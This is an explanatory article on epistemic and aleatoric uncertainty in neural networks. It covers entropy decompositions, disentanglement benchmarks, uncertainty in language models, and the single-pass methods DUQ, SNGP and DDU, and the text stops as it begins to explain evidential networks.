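# Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Neural Networks, and the Methods That Estimate Them in a Single Pass

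## What the two kinds of uncertainty are and how they are measured

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that estimates how much to trust a model's predictions. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training fits to examples. It returns an answer for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and a regression network gives a number such as a distance. Neither output shows whether the uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome or from gaps in the training, so researchers distinguish two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, is the uncertainty about an outcome that remains even when its true probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, comes from not knowing those probabilities.

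A coin toss illustrates the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half. Someone with a bent coin of unknown bias, and no reason to favour either side, gives the same probability. The first person learns nothing about the coin from more tosses, while the second can learn its bias to within about five percentage points from 100 tosses. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use this case to show that a single probability cannot represent the distinction, since averaging over all possible biases gives one half for both coins. Representing it requires a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. This distribution is concentrated entirely at one half for the fair coin and spread from 0 to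 1 for the unknown coin.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters when a system can decline to answer, pass the case to a person or collect more data, but not when someone must bet immediately.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that neither kind of uncertainty is a fixed property of a problem. Both depend on the inputs, the class of models and the assumptions made before seeing any data. Their example is a classifier that separates two classes by drawing a rectangle around one of them. If the rectangle must be upright, the data determine the labels of two of three new points, because every rectangle that fits the data labels them the same way. If it can also be tilted, the data determine none of the three labels. Adding an input can also lower aleatoric uncertainty, since two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly on two, but it raises epistemic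 uncertainty because the richer model needs more data. Estimated epistemic uncertainty can therefore be low when the model class is narrow, even if that class is wrong. Most methods assume that the model class contains the truth, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider fairly safe for deep networks because they are so flexible.

### Two variances in regression

The method that brought the distinction into mainstream deep learning comes from Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* One of their tasks was to estimate the depth of every pixel in a photograph. For each pixel the network predicts two numbers: the depth, and s, the logarithm of the variance of the noise around it. Training minimises

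loss = ½ exp(−s) (y − prediction)² + ½ s

where y is the measured depth. The training data contain no labels for s. The network learns it from the size of its own errors.

Suppose the squared error on a pixel is 4. A predicted variance of 1 (s = 0) gives a loss of 2.00. A variance of 4 gives 1.19, the lowest possible loss. A variance of 100 nearly eliminates the error term, but the ½ s term raises the loss to 2.32. A variance of ¼ makes the error term four times as large as it is at a variance of 1, and the loss is 7.31. The best s is always the logarithm of the squared error, but the network cannot predict the error on a single pixel, so s settles near the logarithm of the average squared error for pixels that look alike. Pixels with a large predicted variance also have less effect on the weights, which makes training more robust to bad labels. In their experiments, Kendall and Gal used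 a version of this loss with absolute errors instead of squared ones, because it usually works better on images.

This gives the aleatoric part. For the epistemic part, they used Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random units of a network at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the same input through the network many times, and uses the spread of the outputs as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Each run is meant to represent one set of weights that is plausible given the data. An ensemble instead measures the spread across several networks trained separately on the same task.

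The total variance is the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric variances. If two runs predict depths of 4 and 6 metres with noise variances of 1 and 3, the epistemic variance is 1 (the variance of 4 and 6 around their mean of 5), the aleatoric variance is 2 (the average of 1 and 3), and the total is 3.

Kendall and Gal tested whether the estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty behave as expected by varying the amount of training data and by using out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on. They used Make3D, a depth dataset; CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel; and NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes.

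| Training data | Test data | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make3D, a quarter | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Make3D, half | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Make3D, all | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Make3D, a quarter | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Make3D, all | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| CamVid, a quarter | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| CamVid, all | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| CamVid, a quarter | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
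| CamVid, all | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The Make3D rows list variances. The CamVid rows list entropy for aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the network's raw class scores, in thousandths, for epistemic uncertainty, so the Make3D and CamVid values are not comparable.

These results are old, but they set the pattern for later tests. On Make3D, the epistemic variance fell by almost two thirds as the data quadrupled, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. Kendall and Gal concluded that more data explain away epistemic uncertainty, and that aleatoric uncertainty does not rise on unfamiliar inputs. The CamVid rows do not fit this conclusion well. The model trained on all the road scenes had more than twice as much aleatoric entropy on indoor rooms (0.264) as on road scenes (0.111). The loss does not constrain the noise output for kinds of images absent from training. Training on more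 road scenes also did not reduce epistemic uncertainty about rooms, which rose from 10.9 to 11.8.

Estimating epistemic uncertainty with dropout was too slow for real-time use. Kendall and Gal's network processed an image in 150 milliseconds, and the aleatoric output added almost nothing to that, but taking 50 dropout samples often made it 50 times slower, or about 7.5 seconds per image. They named real-time epistemic uncertainty as a goal for future research. Single-pass methods are meant to meet that goal by estimating uncertainty from one run of one network. Some measure an input's distance from the training data, while evidential networks predict a second-order distribution directly.

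### The entropy split

For classification the usual measure is entropy, which counts in bits how unpredictable a label is. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 and a fair coin has 1 bit. For probabilities p the formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p. Given an ensemble, or a set of dropout runs, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it splits as follows:

total = average entropy of the members + mutual information

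The average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions counts as aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the average uncertainty about the label that would remain if we knew which member was right. The mutual information between the label and the choice of member counts as epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much we would learn about the label by finding out which member is right, and it grows as the members' predictions disagree more.

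If two models in an ensemble both output 50/50, their average prediction is also 50/50, and its entropy, the total uncertainty, is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model instead outputs 90/10 and the other 10/90, the average and the total stay the same, but each model's entropy is only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits of the total are epistemic.

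*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that mutual information often fails to measure ignorance, although the arithmetic is sound. The paper requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty to be highest under complete ignorance, which for a coin means that every bias is equally plausible. Mutual information is only 0.28 bit in that case, but it is the full 1 bit for someone who has narrowed the options down to a two-headed or a two-tailed coin and therefore knows far more. The paper also objects to the aleatoric measure, which averages over the possible biases using the probabilities the model assigns to them, so the estimate of the noise is poor when those probabilities are poor. Under complete ignorance the true noise could be anywhere between 0 and 1 bit, yet the formula gives a single figure.

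Not everyone accepts the requirement. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that epistemic uncertainty in the two-coin case is maximal if it is defined as disagreement, since the two candidates contradict each other completely, but close to minimal if it is defined by the number of models still possible. If it is defined by distance from the training data, it can't be determined without knowing where those data lie. The dispute is about what the term should mean, so no experiment will settle it.

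One proposed fix replaces entropy with variance, computed separately for each label. For the pair at 90/10 and 10/90, this gives 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this version on the grounds that it avoids the violations. In the form given here, variance does not avoid all of them. Epistemic variance is 1/12 when every bias is equally plausible and 1/4 in the two-coin case, so it is still higher in the two-coin case, as it was with entropy. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already noted this weakness of variance.

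In a small ensemble, the split can count disagreement between members as mostly aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose four of five members are certain of one label and the fifth gives a rival label 1%. The split returns 0.016 bit of aleatoric and 0.005 bit of epistemic uncertainty, even though the uncertainty arose only because one member differed from the rest. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that this follows from the formula. With N members, some combinations of the two parts cannot occur once the average entropy drops below 1/N bit, and for very confident predictions the aleatoric part must be the larger. The paper proves the exact boundary for two classes and supports it with simulations for more. In its experiments on two standard sets of small images, the epistemic share of the total fell as the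 networks grew from 4 to 41 million weights, reaching about 20% in the largest. Adding members raised that share. A low epistemic score from a handful of large, confident networks is therefore weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty is low.

### Reducible by which data?

Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, tests that definition with a small constructed example. Inputs come from two regions, A and B. A hidden fair coin, tossed once, sets the label of every input in B. Each label in A comes from its own coin toss, independent of the hidden one. All the training data come from A, and the task is to predict a label in B.

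Before any training, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Anyone who knew how the hidden coin fell would have no uncertainty, so the whole bit is epistemic by the entropy split. But a million examples from A do not reduce it, because they carry no information about the hidden coin, while one example from B removes it completely. The uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the standard measure but aleatoric by the standard definition.

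One reply is that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data from somewhere. Young accepts this and observes that whether an uncertainty is reducible then depends on the source of data. This gives three categories: noise, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only a different kind of data would remove. The sharp contradiction also requires a training set with no examples from B. If one example in 10,000 comes from B, the uncertainty does shrink, but only over roughly 10,000 examples. The reply makes the definition consistent, but it doesn't justify the common practice of responding to high epistemic uncertainty with more samples from the usual source. The CamVid model was no less uncertain about rooms after training on four times as many road scenes, which may be a real example of ignorance that more of the same data doesn't reduce.

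Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on context in conversation. If a user asks a chatbot a vague question, the chatbot can reduce its uncertainty about the right answer only if it can ask a follow-up question. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the two categories fit such systems poorly. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post, recounts an earlier version of this point, which Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made about engineering models in 2009. They wrote that modellers use the labels to tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

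Young also used the construction to check ensembles. In a noisy variant, labels in B match the hidden coin 90% of the time, so the true probabilities are either 90/10 or 10/90. The correct epistemic uncertainty is the 0.53 bit of the earlier example, or 0.368 nats using natural logarithms. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks, and their mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Every network had learned the best single prediction, 50/50, and because they all agreed, the epistemic uncertainty looked like pure noise.

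That result applies to networks trained over many versions of a problem, where one best prediction exists. Ensembles that fit a single fixed dataset exactly have a different fault. For linear models with more weights than examples, Young proves that the members' disagreement depends on the size of their random starting weights. Doubling that size quadruples the variance, regardless of the true epistemic uncertainty. Real ensembles of deep networks lie somewhere between these two cases, and how close they come to the right value has to be measured experimentally.

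### Whether the two estimates come apart in practice

If the two estimates measure different things, they should often rank inputs differently. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen methods and tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They applied the entropy split to the twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution. For every one of these, the rank correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty was at least 0.78, where 1 means identical order. Some correlation is genuine, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

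The same benchmark shows why the choice of test matters. One test was to tell clean photographs from artificially corrupted ones, scored by AUROC. This is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case (here a corrupted photograph) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another test measured calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a method is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A method can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Temperature scaling, a simple rescaling of the output probabilities, greatly improved calibration, but its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was no better than that of an ordinary network.

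Later work has qualified the finding on correlation. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, 2026) uses regression tasks that pair inputs from 13 real tables with artificial outcomes, so the correct value of each uncertainty is known. The true values of the two uncertainties had a correlation of 0.42. The estimates from Monte Carlo dropout were slightly more correlated than the true values (by 0.08), and those from ensembles slightly less (by 0.07). The excess correlation was larger when the epistemic part also had to cover the predictor's own errors. These are small regression problems, so they do not overturn the ImageNet result, but they show that correlation between the estimates is, on its own, weak evidence that a method fails to separate the two uncertainties.

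Low correlation between the two estimates does not prove that they are accurate. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports that training the estimates on separate weights and separate targets makes them much less correlated. But in tests by Wizgall and colleagues, the methods with the least excess correlation were not the closest to the truth. Detecting unfamiliar inputs, the most common proxy test for epistemic uncertainty, also proved unreliable. When models trained on white wines were tested on detecting red ones, the methods ranked in the same order as they did when compared with the truth. This agreement largely disappeared when the test used only red and white wines equally far from the training data.

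The starkest failure occurs in language models. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested uncertainty estimators on questions with several right answers. They used 468 questions from an existing set called MAQA and 2,553 from another called AmbigQA. For each question, they estimated the true distribution of answers by counting how often Wikipedia states each one. Asked for one component of the fire triangle, for example, a perfect model would answer heat 35% of the time, fuel 36% and oxygen 29%. They defined the true epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and the model's own, which measures the gap between the two. They then scored each estimator by the chance that it ranks a question with a larger gap above one with a smaller gap. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

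The experiments covered six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The estimators included semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, and the mutual information of an ensemble of three models. The comparison dataset was TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer.

| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
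|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On MAQA, the ensemble did no better than guessing. Tomov and colleagues trained small networks to estimate the gap from the models' internal activations, and these scored at most 0.65 on MAQA.

When a question has only one right answer, a model that spreads its probability widely must give that answer little probability, so high entropy guarantees a large gap between the model's distribution and the true one. This doesn't hold when there are several right answers, because a wide spread may then be exactly correct. For example, if three models are asked to name a component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen) and each is certain of a different one, they disagree as much as three models can, but the average of their predictions is almost perfect.

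The Wikipedia counts stand in for the true distribution, and nobody has shown that a language model with unlimited data would converge on them. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026. Neither limitation affects the proof that Tomov and colleagues give alongside the experiment. They prove that for any predicted distribution, one possible true distribution matches it exactly and another differs from it greatly, so no score computed from the prediction alone can distinguish ignorance from ambiguity, whatever the size of the model. They recommend building uncertainty estimation into training, and name evidential networks as an example from ordinary classification.

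## Single-pass methods that measure distance from the training data

The last layer of an ordinary classifier gives each class a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 5 gives 99.3%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. The difference grows as an input moves away from the decision boundary, where both classes are equally likely. An input far beyond every training example on one side of the boundary can therefore get a confidence of 99.995%. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) identifies the main fault of softmax confidence as its dependence on distance from the boundary rather than distance from the training data.

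Ensembles can also be certain far from the training data if their members learn similar decision boundaries. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble on two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. The members all separated the crescents with nearly the same diagonal line, so the ensemble was uncertain along that line and certain everywhere else, even far from the data.

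These single-pass methods measure distance from the training data using a network's features, the numbers it computes just before its last layer, because distances between raw images mean little. But training only requires the features to separate the classes, so the network may discard all other information. A network that can distinguish bananas from limes by colour alone may give a yellow taxi the same features as a banana. This is called feature collapse, and no calculation on the features can then tell the two apart. A distance-based method therefore needs both an output layer that measures distance and features that preserve it.

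### DUQ: distance to the nearest centroid

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax layer with one centroid per class, a point that marks where the features of that class should lie. For each class c, the network multiplies the features by a matrix specific to that class and computes

K = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d² is the mean squared difference between the result and the centroid, and σ sets how quickly certainty fades. At σ = 0.1, the value used for images, a distance of 0.1 gives K = 0.61, a distance of 0.2 gives 0.14 and a distance of 0.3 gives 0.01. DUQ predicts the class with the highest K and uses that K as its certainty. The values do not have to add up to 1, so an input can score close to 0 for every class. A softmax layer cannot express "none of these".

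The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

loss = −Σ [y log K + (1 − y) log(1 − K)]

Here y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Minimising the loss pulls an example's features towards the right centroid and pushes them away from the rest. Each centroid is a moving average of its class's features, to which a new batch usually contributes 0.1% to 1%. Researchers tried networks of this type in the 1990s but abandoned them because the centroids were unstable and the training signal faded. Updating the centroids slowly addresses the instability, and the yes-or-no loss addresses the fading signal.

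None of this prevents feature collapse, so DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the loss:

λ (‖gradient‖² − 1)²

The gradient measures how fast the sum of the K values changes as the input changes, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is two-sided, meaning it rises if the output changes too quickly or too slowly. A one-sided penalty, max(0, ‖gradient‖² − 1), only discourages fast changes. A network that maps every input to the same features has a gradient of 0, so its penalty is 0 in the one-sided version and λ in the two-sided version. On the crescents, DUQ with a one-sided penalty or no penalty remained certain in patches well outside the data. With the two-sided penalty, it was certain only near the data.

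van Amersfoort and colleagues call their own explanation for this speculative. The penalty acts only along the direction of the gradient, and the network could still ignore changes in every direction perpendicular to it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which leaves 3,071 such directions. They also have no formal way to separate the two uncertainties. An input far from all centroids is a case of epistemic uncertainty, and one that falls between two neighbouring centroids is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, but both simply get a lower K.

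DUQ was tested by training it on one set of images and measuring how well its certainty separated them from another set. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and SVHN contains house numbers. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
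|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |

DUQ clearly beat the ensemble on images of clothing and roughly matched it on photographs. The penalty made little difference on clothing, but without it DUQ did worse than an ordinary network on photographs. A pass through the training data took DUQ 103 seconds, against 21 for an ordinary network and 105 for five of them, but at prediction time DUQ was about four times faster than the ensemble.

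### SNGP: a worst-case argument and a Gaussian process

Liu and colleagues start by asking what a model should predict when it has no relevant data, which they treat as a game against an opponent who chooses the true probabilities for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose there are two labels and the penalty is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that sums the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcome. A 90/10 prediction scores 0.02 if the likelier label occurs and 1.62 if it does not. A 50/50 prediction scores 0.5 either way, the lowest possible worst-case score.

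Liu and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to use the model's predicted probabilities for inputs from the training domain, to give every label the same probability elsewhere, and to average the two, weighted by how likely the input is to belong to the domain. If the model gives one of two labels 98% and the input has an even chance of belonging, the average is 74%. Because the strategy requires an estimate of whether an input belongs, they call distance awareness a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimates. A model is distance aware if its uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data.

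Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), has one component for each requirement. To preserve distances, the features must satisfy a two-sided bound:

L₁ × input distance ≤ feature distance ≤ L₂ × input distance

with L₁ between 0 and 1 and L₂ above 1. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, and the upper limit stops trivial changes to an input from moving its features a long way. The proof applies to residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. If the correction changes by at most α times the change in the input, the block can shrink a distance to no less than 1 − α times its original size and stretch it to no more than 1 + α times. These factors multiply from block to block. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, a distance may shrink to a thousandth of its size or grow 58-fold, so in a deep network the guarantee excludes complete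 collapse but permits something close to it.

Spectral normalization keeps α small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After each training step, SNGP estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a set limit. The proof requires a limit below 1, but Liu and colleagues leave it adjustable because other parts of a network, such as dropout, also affect how much the network stretches distances.

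SNGP measures distance by replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Under this distribution, the outputs for two inputs are strongly correlated when their features are similar, and the correlation falls to almost zero as the features move apart. Training examples therefore reduce the variance of the outputs for inputs near them, while the variance stays close to its starting value of 1 for inputs far from all of them.

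An exact calculation is too expensive for large datasets, so SNGP uses two approximations. It first passes the features through 1,024 cosine functions with fixed random settings. A weighted sum of these random features behaves approximately like the Gaussian process, which leaves only the weights to learn. A Laplace approximation then describes the uncertainty about those weights as a Gaussian distribution around their trained values, with the inverse covariance

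I + Σ p(1 − p) ΦΦᵀ

The sum runs over the training examples. Φ holds an example's 1,024 cosine values, and p is the probability the model assigns to the class in question. Each example lowers the variance for inputs with a similar Φ, and an input unlike any training example keeps most of its initial variance. An example with p = 0.5 has about 25 times the weight in the sum of one with p = 0.99. To make a prediction, SNGP averages the softmax probabilities over the remaining spread in the raw scores, which pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities. The experiments used ten samples for this average, all from the last layer, so the rest of the network ran once.

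Liu and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes of photograph and is therefore harder to tell apart from CIFAR-10. They also trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise requests for 150 services, and tested whether it could detect 1,500 requests that fit none of them. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. A perfect score is again 1, but the score for guessing depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test.

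| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Time per image (ms) | Out-of-scope requests | Time per request (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 | 0.757 | 10.4 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 | 0.862 | 84.5 |
| DUQ | 0.973 | 0.854 | 8.7 | 0.806 | 15.6 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 | 0.733 | 17.4 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 | 0.831 | 18.9 |
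| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 | 0.880 | 17.4 |

SNGP had the best detection score in all three tests and took about a fifth of the ensemble's time or less. On the requests, its AUROC was 0.969, against 0.897 for ordinary BERT. Spectral normalization alone did worse than ordinary BERT on the requests, but adding it to the Gaussian process improved the results. The ensemble was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, at 96.6% against SNGP's 95.9%.

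### DDU: separate scores for the two uncertainties

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU; Mukhoti et al., 2023) keeps the softmax layer and also measures the density of an input's features. It trains a residual network with spectral normalization, then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. DDU assigns high epistemic uncertainty to inputs whose features have low density under these distributions, and it uses the entropy of the softmax output as the aleatoric uncertainty (as described in *probly*, a software package with a benchmark; Hofman, Damke et al., 2026).

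A digit halfway between a 3 and an 8 may have features in a region with many training examples and still get a 50/50 prediction, which means its epistemic uncertainty is low and its aleatoric uncertainty is high. The features of a picture of a shoe should lie in a low-density region, which means high epistemic uncertainty. The shoe's softmax entropy is not very informative, because it depends on how far the features lie from the decision boundary.

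### Whether distance is the right thing to measure

An example from van Amersfoort and colleagues applies to all these methods. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, both usually within a few units of zero, and only the sign of the first affects the label. A new input has the values 1 and 1,000. The system should flag this input if the second number is a medical measurement, but should ignore that number if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet. Because the training data may be identical in both cases, whoever chooses the distance measure has to decide which changes matter. Sensitivity to irrelevant changes can also reduce accuracy. DUQ's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.2% without the gradient penalty and 93.2% with it.

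*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* objects on more basic grounds that distance alone does not determine epistemic uncertainty, which in Bayesian terms depends on which models are still plausible. If the model separates two classes with a straight line, all plausible lines may assign a very distant point to the same class, and the epistemic uncertainty there is then low. On this view, confidence far from the data is a mistake only if some plausible model disagrees. Defenders of distance awareness can reply that a straight line is rarely the right model so far from the data, which again raises the question of how much to trust the model class.

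In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested whether preserving distances is what makes these methods work. They trained DUQ, SNGP and DDU on handwritten digits with constraints of varying strength, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees and measured how well each uncertainty score ranked wrong answers above right ones. A stronger constraint should have improved the rankings, but for DUQ it was associated with worse ones (a correlation of −0.83), and for SNGP and DDU the relationship was moderate or weak. They also found no strong link between the constraint and out-of-distribution detection. They suggest this is because the constraints preserve distances between pixel values, and those distances mean little for images.

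Postels and colleagues also tested how well the scores identify wrong answers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was 0.87 for Monte Carlo dropout, 0.85 for an ensemble, 0.83 for SNGP, 0.78 for ordinary softmax entropy, 0.77 for DUQ and 0.67 for DDU. In simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, SNGP and softmax entropy both scored 0.85, while DDU scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The test is somewhat unfair to DDU because its density score is not meant to catch errors caused by ambiguity, but the score did not usefully predict mistakes even in unfamiliar weather.

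DUQ has also proved difficult to train. Postels and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, which they blame on noisy centroids, or on a task that required labelling every pixel of a road scene. Liu and colleagues did train DUQ on CIFAR-100, reaching 78.5% accuracy, close to the 79.8% of an ordinary network. Hofman and colleagues report results for DUQ on CIFAR-10 but none on ImageNet. They also ran a test in which each method chose which examples of handwritten letters, from 26 classes, to learn from next. DUQ's average accuracy was 20%, against 93% for an ordinary network that learned from randomly chosen examples. A gap that large suggests that the training failed, rather than that DUQ chose poor examples.

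### What reviews and benchmarks reported in 2026

A survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, rates DUQ and DDU as comparable to ensembles at out-of-distribution detection, and SNGP slightly lower. The main limitation it identifies is that each method describes a single trained network and so misses the disagreement between networks that an ensemble measures. The ratings are based mainly on the papers that introduced DDU and SNGP, and the survey recommends checking such ratings against independent benchmarks.

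The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues is such a check, and its results are less favourable. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, both "near" images that resemble the training classes and "far" images that do not.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
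| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

SNGP did worse than an ordinary network in all four columns. DDU did about as well as the ensemble on CIFAR-10, but much worse than an ordinary network on ImageNet photographs that resembled the training classes. Such photographs are the hardest to detect and arguably the most important.

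The experimental set-up partly explains these results. The ImageNet models started from the weights of a standard pretrained network and trained for only 20 more passes through the data. Pretraining cannot explain the CIFAR-10 results, though, because those networks were trained from scratch. SNGP's spectral limit was 6, too high for the proof by Liu and colleagues to guarantee a lower bound on distances. Hofman and colleagues also scored SNGP by mutual information, whereas Liu and colleagues used a different score that they found worked better for distance-aware models. At the least, SNGP's original advantage depends on settings that a user can easily get wrong.

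### Language models without their training data

DUQ and SNGP change how a network is trained, and DDU needs the features of the training examples. People who use a finished language model can usually do neither, since developers rarely release the training data. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* proposes a score that needs only the model itself. It starts from a standard approximation for small changes in the weights:

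epistemic variance ≈ gᵀ C g

The gradient g measures how much the probability of the answer changes with each weight, and C is the covariance of the weights, which describes how uncertain they remain after training. The method assumes that all weights are equally uncertain and independent, so the epistemic estimate is the squared length of g multiplied by an unknown constant. One forward pass gives the probability p of the answer, and one backward pass gives g. The aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p). For answers of several words, the method uses the average probability of the word pieces.

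The assumption removes the only term that contained information about the training data. Suppose a model has two weights, one with a variance of 0.01 and the other with a variance of 1. If one answer depends only on the first weight and another depends equally strongly on only the second, both get the same score, although their true variances differ by a factor of 100. The paper argues that estimating C from substitute data can be worse. In a test with a small language model and newsgroup posts, each estimate of C from posts on a single topic understated the uncertainty on that topic. Assuming equal uncertainty in all weights gave a ranking closer to the one from the full data (a correlation of 0.98, against 0.92 to 0.96 for the single-topic estimates).

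The main experiment measured how well each score predicts whether a language model's answer is correct. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over four models.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (gradient) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
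| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The combined score performed best on TruthfulQA and was 46 to 107 times faster to compute than the alternatives that sample several answers. Most of its success came from the aleatoric part. The gradient alone was close to guessing on TriviaQA and only a little better on TruthfulQA, where adding it to the aleatoric part raised the score from 0.60 to 0.63. According to the paper, this is because a model can learn a false fact as firmly as a true one, which leaves no uncertainty about the weights to detect.

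The unknown constant also differs from model to model, so the size of the epistemic score cannot be compared with the aleatoric score or with another model's scores. A classifier trained to predict correctness from the scores of three models did no better than chance when applied to the fourth.

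## Evidential networks: predicting a distribution over probabilities

Distance-based methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from how far an input lies from the training data. An evidential network instead outputs a distribution over probabilities, so a single forward pass gives both a prediction and an estimate of how much evidence supports it. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the standard version for classification.

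Their networks predict a Dirichlet distribution, the usual second-order distribution for class probabilities. For K classes it has K positive parameters, α₁ to α_K, and the density of a set of probabilities p is proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) × p₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

When every parameter is 1, all the exponents are 0, so every set of probabilities is equally plausible. Each observed outcome then adds 1 to the parameter of its class. For a coin we know nothing about, the parameters start at (1, 1) and become (8, 4) after seven heads and three tails.

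An evidential network imitates this counting. Its last layer replaces the softmax function with one that turns negative outputs into zeros. The method treats the result for each class, e_k, as evidence, as if the network had seen e_k similar inputs with that label. The rest is arithmetic:

α_k = e_k + 1

S = α₁ + … + α_K

probability of class k = α_k / S

uncertainty = K / S

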